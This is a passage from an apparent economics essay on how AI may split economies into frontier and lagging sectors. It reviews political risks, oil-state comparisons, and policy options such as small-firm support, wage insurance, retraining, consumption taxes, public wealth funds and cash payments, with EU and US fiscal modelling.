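One objection to Temin's account is that public spending has not simply shrunk. American schools spend considerably more per pupil after inflation than they did in 1980, and Congress expanded public health insurance for poor people in 2010. Another is that voters do not divide neatly by sector. In 2016, Trump won white voters without degrees by a wider margin than any candidate since 1980, while many graduates voted for the Democrats, who favour more social spending.

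The last objection is that political decisions may have created the divide before it began to change politics. Temin traces the divide to decisions in the early 1970s, including President Nixon's appeal to white southerners and the war on drugs, but writes that the two economies became visible only in the 1980s. Politics and the divide could still reinforce each other, but Temin's evidence does not show that a gap in productivity would make the winners withdraw.

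AI could make the winners more or less willing to support the lagging sector. A frontier sector that hires few people has less need for a well-educated workforce, which weakens a practical reason for rich taxpayers to support other people's schools. But AI has so far hurt the job prospects of young graduates, many of them from frontier-sector families. Parents who fear that their children will end up in the lagging sector have a reason to want better wages and services there.

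### When governments no longer need workers

Workers have had political influence partly because others depended on them. They can strike, they pay much of the tax, and armies need them as soldiers. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers what would happen if AI and robots ended this dependence, so that a country's output, inventions and military strength no longer depended on the size or education of its population.

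Carvalho argues that the economic and political elite would then have an incentive to reverse reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. In the most extreme version, rich households cut their ties with everyone else and rely on machines for the services they want. Carvalho calls this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

Carvalho separately argues that governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. Those companies could then buy up much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become part of the state's security apparatus. They could pressure a government or a rival firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho acknowledges that this depends on competitors being unable to catch up cheaply. At present they often can catch up cheaply, since open-weight models are only months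 behind the best closed ones. Workers could lose their bargaining power even without a monopoly, because competing AI companies could also make them unnecessary.

The government could come to depend less on workers for tax revenue. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model, where machines can do every kind of work, output grows from 2,000 to 40,000 while total wages grow only from 2,000 to 4,000. Suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from computing power. Its revenue rises from 600 to 6,600, but the share paid by workers falls from 100% to 18%. The government could abolish taxes on wages and still collect nine times as much as it did before AI. The ability to threaten its finances would then pass from workers to the owners of computing power.

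In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future to the situation in countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that can fund itself by selling oil has little financial reason to invest in its people or answer to them. Drago and Laine argue that AI could give governments and companies the same freedom.

Research on oil and democracy gives the comparison only partial support. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. Oil money can let governments keep taxes low, which can reduce people's demands for a say in government, and it can pay for larger security forces. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals,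 so many oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons.

Some democracies have also remained stable despite resource wealth. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil in the late 1960s, and it still is. Botswana has earned much of its income from diamonds and has held regular elections since independence in 1966. In 2024, its voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. These cases suggest that resource money does less damage where courts, parliaments and competing parties exist before it arrives. The United States, where most of the AI investment is going, already has these institutions.

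AI differs from oil in ways that make Norway a less reassuring example. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay taxes on their wages, so their government still depends on them. Dictators with oil still need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI could do those jobs, that check on rulers would disappear too. AI is less dangerous than oil in one respect, though. Oil money often goes straight to the government, while AI income goes first to private companies, so a government would have to tax those companies, which it might find harder to control than its own voters.

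Carvalho's argument also understates how much power people can have without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and pay less tax than people of working age, yet governments in rich democracies protect their benefits because they vote in large numbers. The comparison is imperfect, since pensioners have working relatives and most voters expect to grow old, but it shows that voting rights can protect people who no longer work. Members of the elite also have competing interests, and a billionaire who helps dismantle courts and elections may lose the protection those institutions provide when a rival takes power.

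All of this concerns a possible future. American workers still receive more than half of what businesses produce, and AI has not yet made any government independent of its workers.

### Why the divide might not be destabilising

Earlier economic upheavals eventually gave ordinary people more power. The government responded to the English riots of the 1830s by sending soldiers into the countryside, and courts passed 252 death sentences. Yet Caprettini and Voth note that the unrest led to institutional reform, and historians have linked it to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote. Carvalho argues that rich countries introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public education because of the threat of socialist revolution. Unions and wider voting rights gave workers peaceful ways to demand a share of the gains.

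British workers waited three generations for large gains from industrialization, and most adults could not vote for much of that time. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 14%, according to Frey and colleagues. Because people worked about 20% longer, their hourly pay fell by roughly 5%. Real wages then rose by 123% over the next 60 years.

Today's workers start from a stronger position than the threshers because they already have votes, unions and welfare states. But the threshers' descendants won many of those gains by threatening to stop production in factories that needed them, and AI could weaken that threat. Workers could still vote to defend their gains, but their strikes would have less force.

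Rising incomes may also win people's support. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers as their industries adopted digital technology. Most workers with medium or high levels of education gained economically, and those who did became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. Studies that look only at the losers from technology miss this larger and quieter group. For much of the twentieth century, telephone operators and dockworkers lost their jobs to machines. But growing industries and better education helped most people move into better-paid work, and there was little organised resistance.

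The British result comes from a period when digital technology helped most office workers. If AI raised the pay of established professionals but kept newcomers out, it would satisfy some voters and frustrate others, probably divided by age. A higher average income would not necessarily calm the frustrated group. Robots made European firms more productive, but voters exposed to automation still moved to the radical right.

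Colantone sees some hope in those gains. In an interview with Bocconi University, where Colantone teaches, the economist argued that competition with cheap imports can destroy a region's industries altogether, while firms that install robots tend to be successful and create income that governments could use to help the people and places that lose out. Voth draws a similar lesson from the threshing machines, and told the American Economic Association that redistribution matters because people are more likely to accept new technology if a welfare system keeps them from losing too much.

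## Policies for the transition, and the part of the divide each acts on

Compensation of the kind Voth recommends helps people after the economy has divided. Governments can also act earlier, by helping weaker firms catch up or by helping workers reach better jobs. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, a subsidy that spreads AI to small firms may narrow the gap between firms but also lead the small firms to hire fewer office staff.

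### Helping smaller firms catch up

In Italy, large companies are 4.7 times as likely as small ones to use AI, compared with 2.9 times in Germany and 1.7 times in the United States. In June 2025, G7 leaders promised to help smaller firms adopt the technology. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, published the resulting recommendations in *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, which draws on work by the OECD.

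Because small firms have few sales over which to spread the cost of adoption, ISED suggests that they buy licences together, share specialists and train staff jointly. It also recommends public computing centres, better rural broadband, loan guarantees and simpler guidance on the law. The OECD advises matching the help to the firm. A firm new to AI needs a good internet connection and basic training, while one that builds its own AI tools needs computing power, data and experts. In an OECD survey of four G7 countries, half of small and medium-sized firms said their employees lacked the skills to use generative AI.

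There is little evidence yet on which of these recommendations to governments work. Information may be the cheapest help. Euro-area firms planned to invest more after researchers told them how many of their rivals had done so. Access to AI alone may not be enough, because struggling business owners in Kenya did worse after consulting an AI mentor. That result supports ISED's proposal to combine loans with advice from people, though such advice costs more.

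Subsidies can also pay firms for things they would have done anyway. Suppose a government pays half the cost of a $20,000 AI project at each of 100 firms, and 70 of them would have gone ahead without help. The government spends $1 million to get 30 extra projects, or about $33,000 each. Grants may also keep badly run firms in business, which would slow the movement of workers to better ones.

Competition policy acts on the prices that all these firms pay. ISED blames weak competition in cloud computing for restrictive terms and high costs. Credits that help small firms pay for cloud services would leave this problem in place, and much of the money would go to the dominant providers. Shared public computing centres would give customers an alternative. Rules that make switching easier could also help. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers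 to let customers move to a rival.

Cheaper AI could harm some workers, however. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which a single AI supplier charges more than competing suppliers would. Firms then adopt AI more slowly and replace fewer workers, though output is lower. In Athey and Scott Morton's double harm, by contrast, a high price raises the cost of living without bringing back jobs. The two models differ mainly in whether firms respond to a higher price by keeping more staff. If they do, breaking up a monopoly would displace workers faster, and governments would need a way to compensate them.

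### Helping workers change jobs

People who lose work to new technology often do not recover. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite research finding that a decade after machines replaced American telephone operators, many of the operators were in worse-paid work or had stopped working. Places that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained employment, but almost all of the gains went to newcomers.

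Unemployment insurance is the simplest tool because it already exists and nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff. American states generally pay about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. That may be too short for an office clerk who needs a new qualification. Longer benefits would help, but Marinescu and Skandalis find that people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits run out. Landais, Michaillat and Saez, however, find that governments should pay more generous benefits when jobs are scarce. Dynan and colleagues suggest making longer benefits conditional on training or other steps towards a new job.

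Unemployment insurance does little for graduates looking for their first job, the group AI has affected most clearly so far, because it generally covers only people with a recent work history.

Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $50,000 to $36,000 would have received $7,000 a year. At that rate, a scheme with a million recipients would cost $7 billion a year.

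The evidence on wage insurance is encouraging. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Another study found no notable difference in long-run earnings, which reduces the concern that the subsidy traps people in poor jobs. But both studies covered workers who lost jobs to trade, and younger people might respond differently.

The main objection is that it would be unfair to give two people doing the same job for the same pay different amounts because one of them used to earn more. Limiting the scheme to people who lost their jobs to AI would also be hard, because employers rarely have a single reason for layoffs. Dynan and colleagues suggest basing eligibility on signs of structural change, such as mass layoffs or shrinking employment in an occupation. Congress would have to legislate again in any case, since the trade programme's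 authorisation lapsed and nobody laid off after 30 June 2022 can join it.

Retraining has the most disputed record. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and employment services, partly because many American schemes have disappointed. Programmes built around particular industries have done much better, and Katz and colleagues found that they produce large, lasting gains in earnings. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers need and help participants with practical problems. Because they choose people who are likely to succeed, the gains would probably be smaller if a government opened them to everyone. Trade Adjustment Assistance also raised participants' earnings, but the effect faded within a decade. Hyman thinks this may be because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI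 changes them faster, a series of short courses may be better than one long one.

Even successful retraining might not narrow the pay gap between occupations. Jackson and Kanik divide workers into those AI can replace, those who help to build AI, such as engineers, and those who do neither, such as nurses. While AI is replacing the first group, that group's pay has to match the price of AI. The ratio of engineers' pay to that group's pay then depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. If engineers account for half the cost of producing AI, the ratio quadruples each time AI's productivity doubles. Retraining a data clerk as an engineer therefore greatly raises that person's pay but does not raise the pay of the remaining clerks. The model assumes that AI replaces clerks perfectly. In practice, a large increase in the number of engineers would probably reduce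 their pay.

Some barriers to entering growing occupations are legal. Governments set many of the licensing rules, so they could shorten the required training or accept qualifications earned elsewhere. Since 2019, Arizona has recognised many licences from other states. This helps a nurse who moves there from Ohio, but a clerk who wants to become a nurse still has to train. The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not, and found that licensing raises pay but reduces employment. Reform would cost taxpayers little, but established professionals oppose it because they would face more competition and because lower standards could harm patients and customers.

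Governments could also act on hiring. A firm that trains a beginner may lose that person to a rival, so firms train too few people. Dynan and colleagues suggest that the public sector could train some beginners. They also consider abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing someone by about 15%. This would make workers cheaper relative to machines, but those taxes pay for much of Americans' pensions and health care in old age, so the government would need another source of revenue.

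### Taxing income as it moves to owners

Governments in rich countries generally tax pay more heavily than income from capital, so they collect less when income shifts from workers to owners. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the richest fifth of American households pay about 26% of their income in federal tax on average, but would pay only about 15% on extra capital income from AI. In their most extreme scenario, AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years and owners receive the whole gain. Federal debt ends up lower than it would otherwise have been by 49% of GDP. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if the richest fifth received the same gain as a mixture of pay and capital income.

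In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend starting with taxes on consumption rather than higher taxes on capital during a stage when wages shrink but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In their model, a permanent 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. Owners of capital therefore pay the tax when they spend, but it does not discourage them from investing.

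A consumption tax takes the same proportion of everyone's spending, so Korinek and Lockwood pair it with an equal payment to each person. Suppose one household spends $20,000 a year and another $180,000. A 20% tax raises $4,000 from the first and $36,000 from the second. If the government gives each $20,000, the poorer household is $16,000 better off. The tax would be unpopular with pensioners, who would pay it on savings that the government may already have taxed as wages. The United States also has no national sales tax to build on, whereas European countries could raise theirs.

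Korinek and Lockwood use the same reasoning to judge proposals for taxing AI directly. A tax on chips or data centres discourages investment, as a tax on factory machines would. A tax on the tokens or robot services that households buy is a consumption tax, but extending it to businesses would raise the cost of producing everything else. They make an exception for taxes on profits beyond what an investor needed to go ahead. If a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return and earns 20%, the government can tax the extra 12 percentage points without deterring the investment. Such profits are hard to tell apart from a fair reward for taking a risk.

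In the later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, AI systems own much of the capital and use its output for purposes that don't benefit people, so a tax on human spending would miss most of the economy. They treat the machines' capital like a forest from which people take some timber each year and leave the rest to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4%. No country is close to such an economy, which resembles the separate machine economy that Korinek imagined in 2018.

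Their ranking changes if taxes can influence what inventors develop. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that a tax on robots could steer companies towards tools that make workers more productive. This works only while human labour has considerable value. The case for steering is therefore strongest early on, when governments know least about which technologies to steer.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, total output rises, so a government can tax the engineers who build AI and compensate the people it replaces, leaving no group of workers worse off. If the government only wants to keep displaced workers at their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because a smaller share of the engineers' growing pay is enough. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. When one company controls AI, a tax on its profits cannot cover the compensation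 in the early years but eventually can.

This recommendation follows from Jackson and Kanik's assumption that people make AI without machines, which means well-paid engineers receive much of the gain. But in the current boom, most of the spending goes on chips and buildings, and companies such as Nvidia earn very large profits, so a government that taxed only engineers would miss much of the money. Taxes on pay also do no harm in the model because everyone works the same hours regardless of tax.

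### Public stakes and cash payments

A government that owns shares in AI companies would receive part of their profits without raising a tax. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's, could hold the shares on everyone's behalf. Under "universal basic capital", each citizen would own some directly. Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise in advance to share exceptionally large profits. Korinek and Lockwood favour these schemes partly as insurance. If AI replaces many workers, the shares should earn more as revenue from taxes on wages falls. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but the government still has that tax revenue.

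A public fund worth 20% of GDP would bring in 1% of GDP a year if it earned 5%. Building one in the United States would cost more than $6 trillion, and if the government borrowed the money, interest would use up much of the income. Share prices already include investors' hopes for AI, so a fund that bought at the top of a boom could lose heavily. Critics can add that a state with a stake in AI companies has a reason to regulate them gently. Windfall clauses avoid the cost to taxpayers, but they are voluntary.

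Cash payments would make a divide easier to live with but would not move anyone into the frontier sector. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or almost a tenth of GDP. Critics usually object that people would stop working. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes that amount for three years, and found that they worked one to two hours a week less than a comparison group. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. The trial was temporary and Alaska's dividend is small, so both are imperfect guides to the effects of a large, permanent income.

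Many people want work as well as money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who imagined a future in which machines did almost all paid work. Of these, 39% preferred a public programme that guaranteed a job, 31% a monthly payment to every adult, and 6% wanted neither. In a refugee camp experiment, paid work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did.

### Would growth pay for public services?

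All these policies need money, and even a richer economy may not provide enough. Most research on taxes and automation leaves out the cost of public services. Henrik Kleven and Owen Zidar (2026), for example, find that automation calls for more progressive taxes on pay, but their model has no public-service sector. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model a market sector alongside a tax-funded sector that provides health care, education and public administration. Public services depend more on labour, and in the main scenario they automate more slowly.

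The government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added (what the economy produces), is

deficit = E − tL × L − tK × (1 − L) − tC × (1 − E) − other

Here E is spending on public services and L is labour income, both as shares of value added. The tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption are tL, tK and tC. The last term is all other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. In the European Union in 2023, E was 18.3%, L was 51.9%, tL was 37.0%, and tK and tC were both 19.6%.

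Automation can change the deficit through the tax base. When one percentage point of value added moves from workers to owners, the government loses 37.0% of it in labour tax and gains 19.6% in capital tax, so the deficit grows by 0.174 percentage points.

The other channel is spending. If public services grow by one point as a share of the economy, the deficit grows by about 1.2 points, because the government spends one point more and also loses consumption tax on the private spending they replace. A fall in their share reduces the deficit at the same rate, so a modest fall can outweigh the effect of a much larger fall in the labour share.

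In the main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises from 54% to 59% in the market sector and from 22% to 25% in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. The result depends on whether the government expands public services as people's demand grows or provides the same quantity as before.

| EU-27, main scenario | Services keep pace with demand | Services held fixed |
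|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | None |
| Change in deficit from the tax base | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Change in deficit from spending | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Total change in deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| Total if foreign investors own all the new capital | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Total if the amount of capital cannot grow | +0.47 points | −0.34 points |

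*Changes are in percentage points of value added. Parts may not add up to totals because of rounding.*

If public services keep pace with demand, the deficit worsens by nearly 1% of value added even though the economy is 12% larger. That would use up the income from a wealth fund worth about 17% of the economy. The deficit worsens mainly because public services' share of the economy does not fall, while the tax base, and so tax revenue, grows more slowly than output. The Baumol effect, which makes services more expensive as wages rise, adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

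If public services such as schools and hospitals stay fixed, the deficit improves by about 1.5%, but private consumption grows by 17%. Public services could instead grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit.

If public services automate as fast as the market sector, the deficit still worsens, by 0.92 points instead of 0.87. Faster automation makes these services cheaper, but people then want more of them, and the extra income goes to owners, whom governments tax lightly.

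How much the deficit worsens depends on national tax systems. It worsens by 1.43 points in Slovakia, where tax on labour is 29 points higher than tax on capital, and by 0.41 in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7. Foreign ownership matters even more, and Europe buys much of its AI from American companies. The increase of 2.9 points assumes that only the owners' home countries tax the income. If European governments taxed it where firms use the capital, the deficit would worsen by 0.8 points if services kept pace with demand and by 0.2 if they stayed fixed.

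The model leaves out several things that matter for a dual economy. It assumes that everyone has a job and earns the same wage, so nobody is stuck in a lagging sector. Unemployment would reduce tax revenue and raise spending on benefits, which is why Bastani and colleagues think they probably understate the pressure. The model also leaves out tasks that AI might create for people, and the main calculations exclude unusually high profits. Finally, it assumes that tax rates do not affect how fast firms automate.

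But they also assume that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If governments raised them only in line with prices, this spending would fall by about 2 points of value added, more than enough to cover the larger deficit. Pensioners would fall behind everyone else.

The scenario is not a forecast either. At the pace the labour share has fallen in past decades, machines would need 25 to 50 years to take over five more points of tasks, though AI could be faster. If the market sector automated ten more points and public services five, the deficit would worsen by 1.77 points.

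American projections are more optimistic, for a reason the model explains. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone gained in proportion, federal debt after 30 years would be lower by 39% of GDP than otherwise. About three quarters of that improvement comes from assuming that spending on pensions, defence and other programmes will grow more slowly than GDP. But most spending outside the largest benefit programmes has stayed roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades. On both continents, AI helps the budget only if voters accept a smaller share of national income for public services or pay higher taxes.

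### Acting now or waiting

By late 2026 governments had proposed much more than they had enacted. The G7 had recommendations for small firms, and the United States had let its main programme for displaced workers lapse. Dynan and colleagues note that Congress moved away from redistribution, with large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025 and large benefit cuts in 2025. According to *We Must Act Now* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article reposted by beSpacific, China decided in July 2026 not to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years, the first time it had left one out.

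AI companies have called for higher taxes, including on themselves. OpenAI proposed in 2026 that governments rely more on taxes on corporate income, on the capital gains of the rich and perhaps on lasting profits from AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that the response would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". These statements are not binding, but a company could bind itself by adopting a windfall clause, without a new law.

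On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warned that AI could become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, and Fortune (2026) reported that they included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost 2,000 people had signed within days.

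The signatories could agree so widely because the statement recommends no particular policy. The economist John Cochrane objected that it asks policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine and said such steering had ruined nuclear power and held back technology in Europe, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that companies are already steering AI towards replacing people, so leaving them alone is also a choice.

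Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. But the case for acting early does not depend on the pessimists being right. Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argued that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt and that AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late."

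History offers some support for both sides. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that the welfare state, the modern income tax and value added tax were all responses to major economic changes, and that some came late. Governments eventually adapted without predicting the future, but the delay hurt people who lived through it, as it did British workers in the early nineteenth century.

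Cochrane's objection is strongest against policies that would do a lot of harm if they were mistaken. A tax on computing power would slow investment now to prevent a harm that may not arrive, and a government that tried to choose which kinds of AI companies should develop could easily choose badly. The objection is much weaker against repairing unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, American states had to expand it quickly, and their outdated systems made many errors and let through a lot of fraud. A better system would be useful in any recession. Dynan and colleagues likewise favour policies that would help whichever scenario comes true.

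Wage insurance and training tied to local employers also pass that test, because they cost little if few people lose their jobs. Public stakes in AI companies are harder to judge. If a government waited for proof that AI will make its owners very rich, it would buy the shares after their price had risen, but if it buys them now, it risks public money on a forecast.
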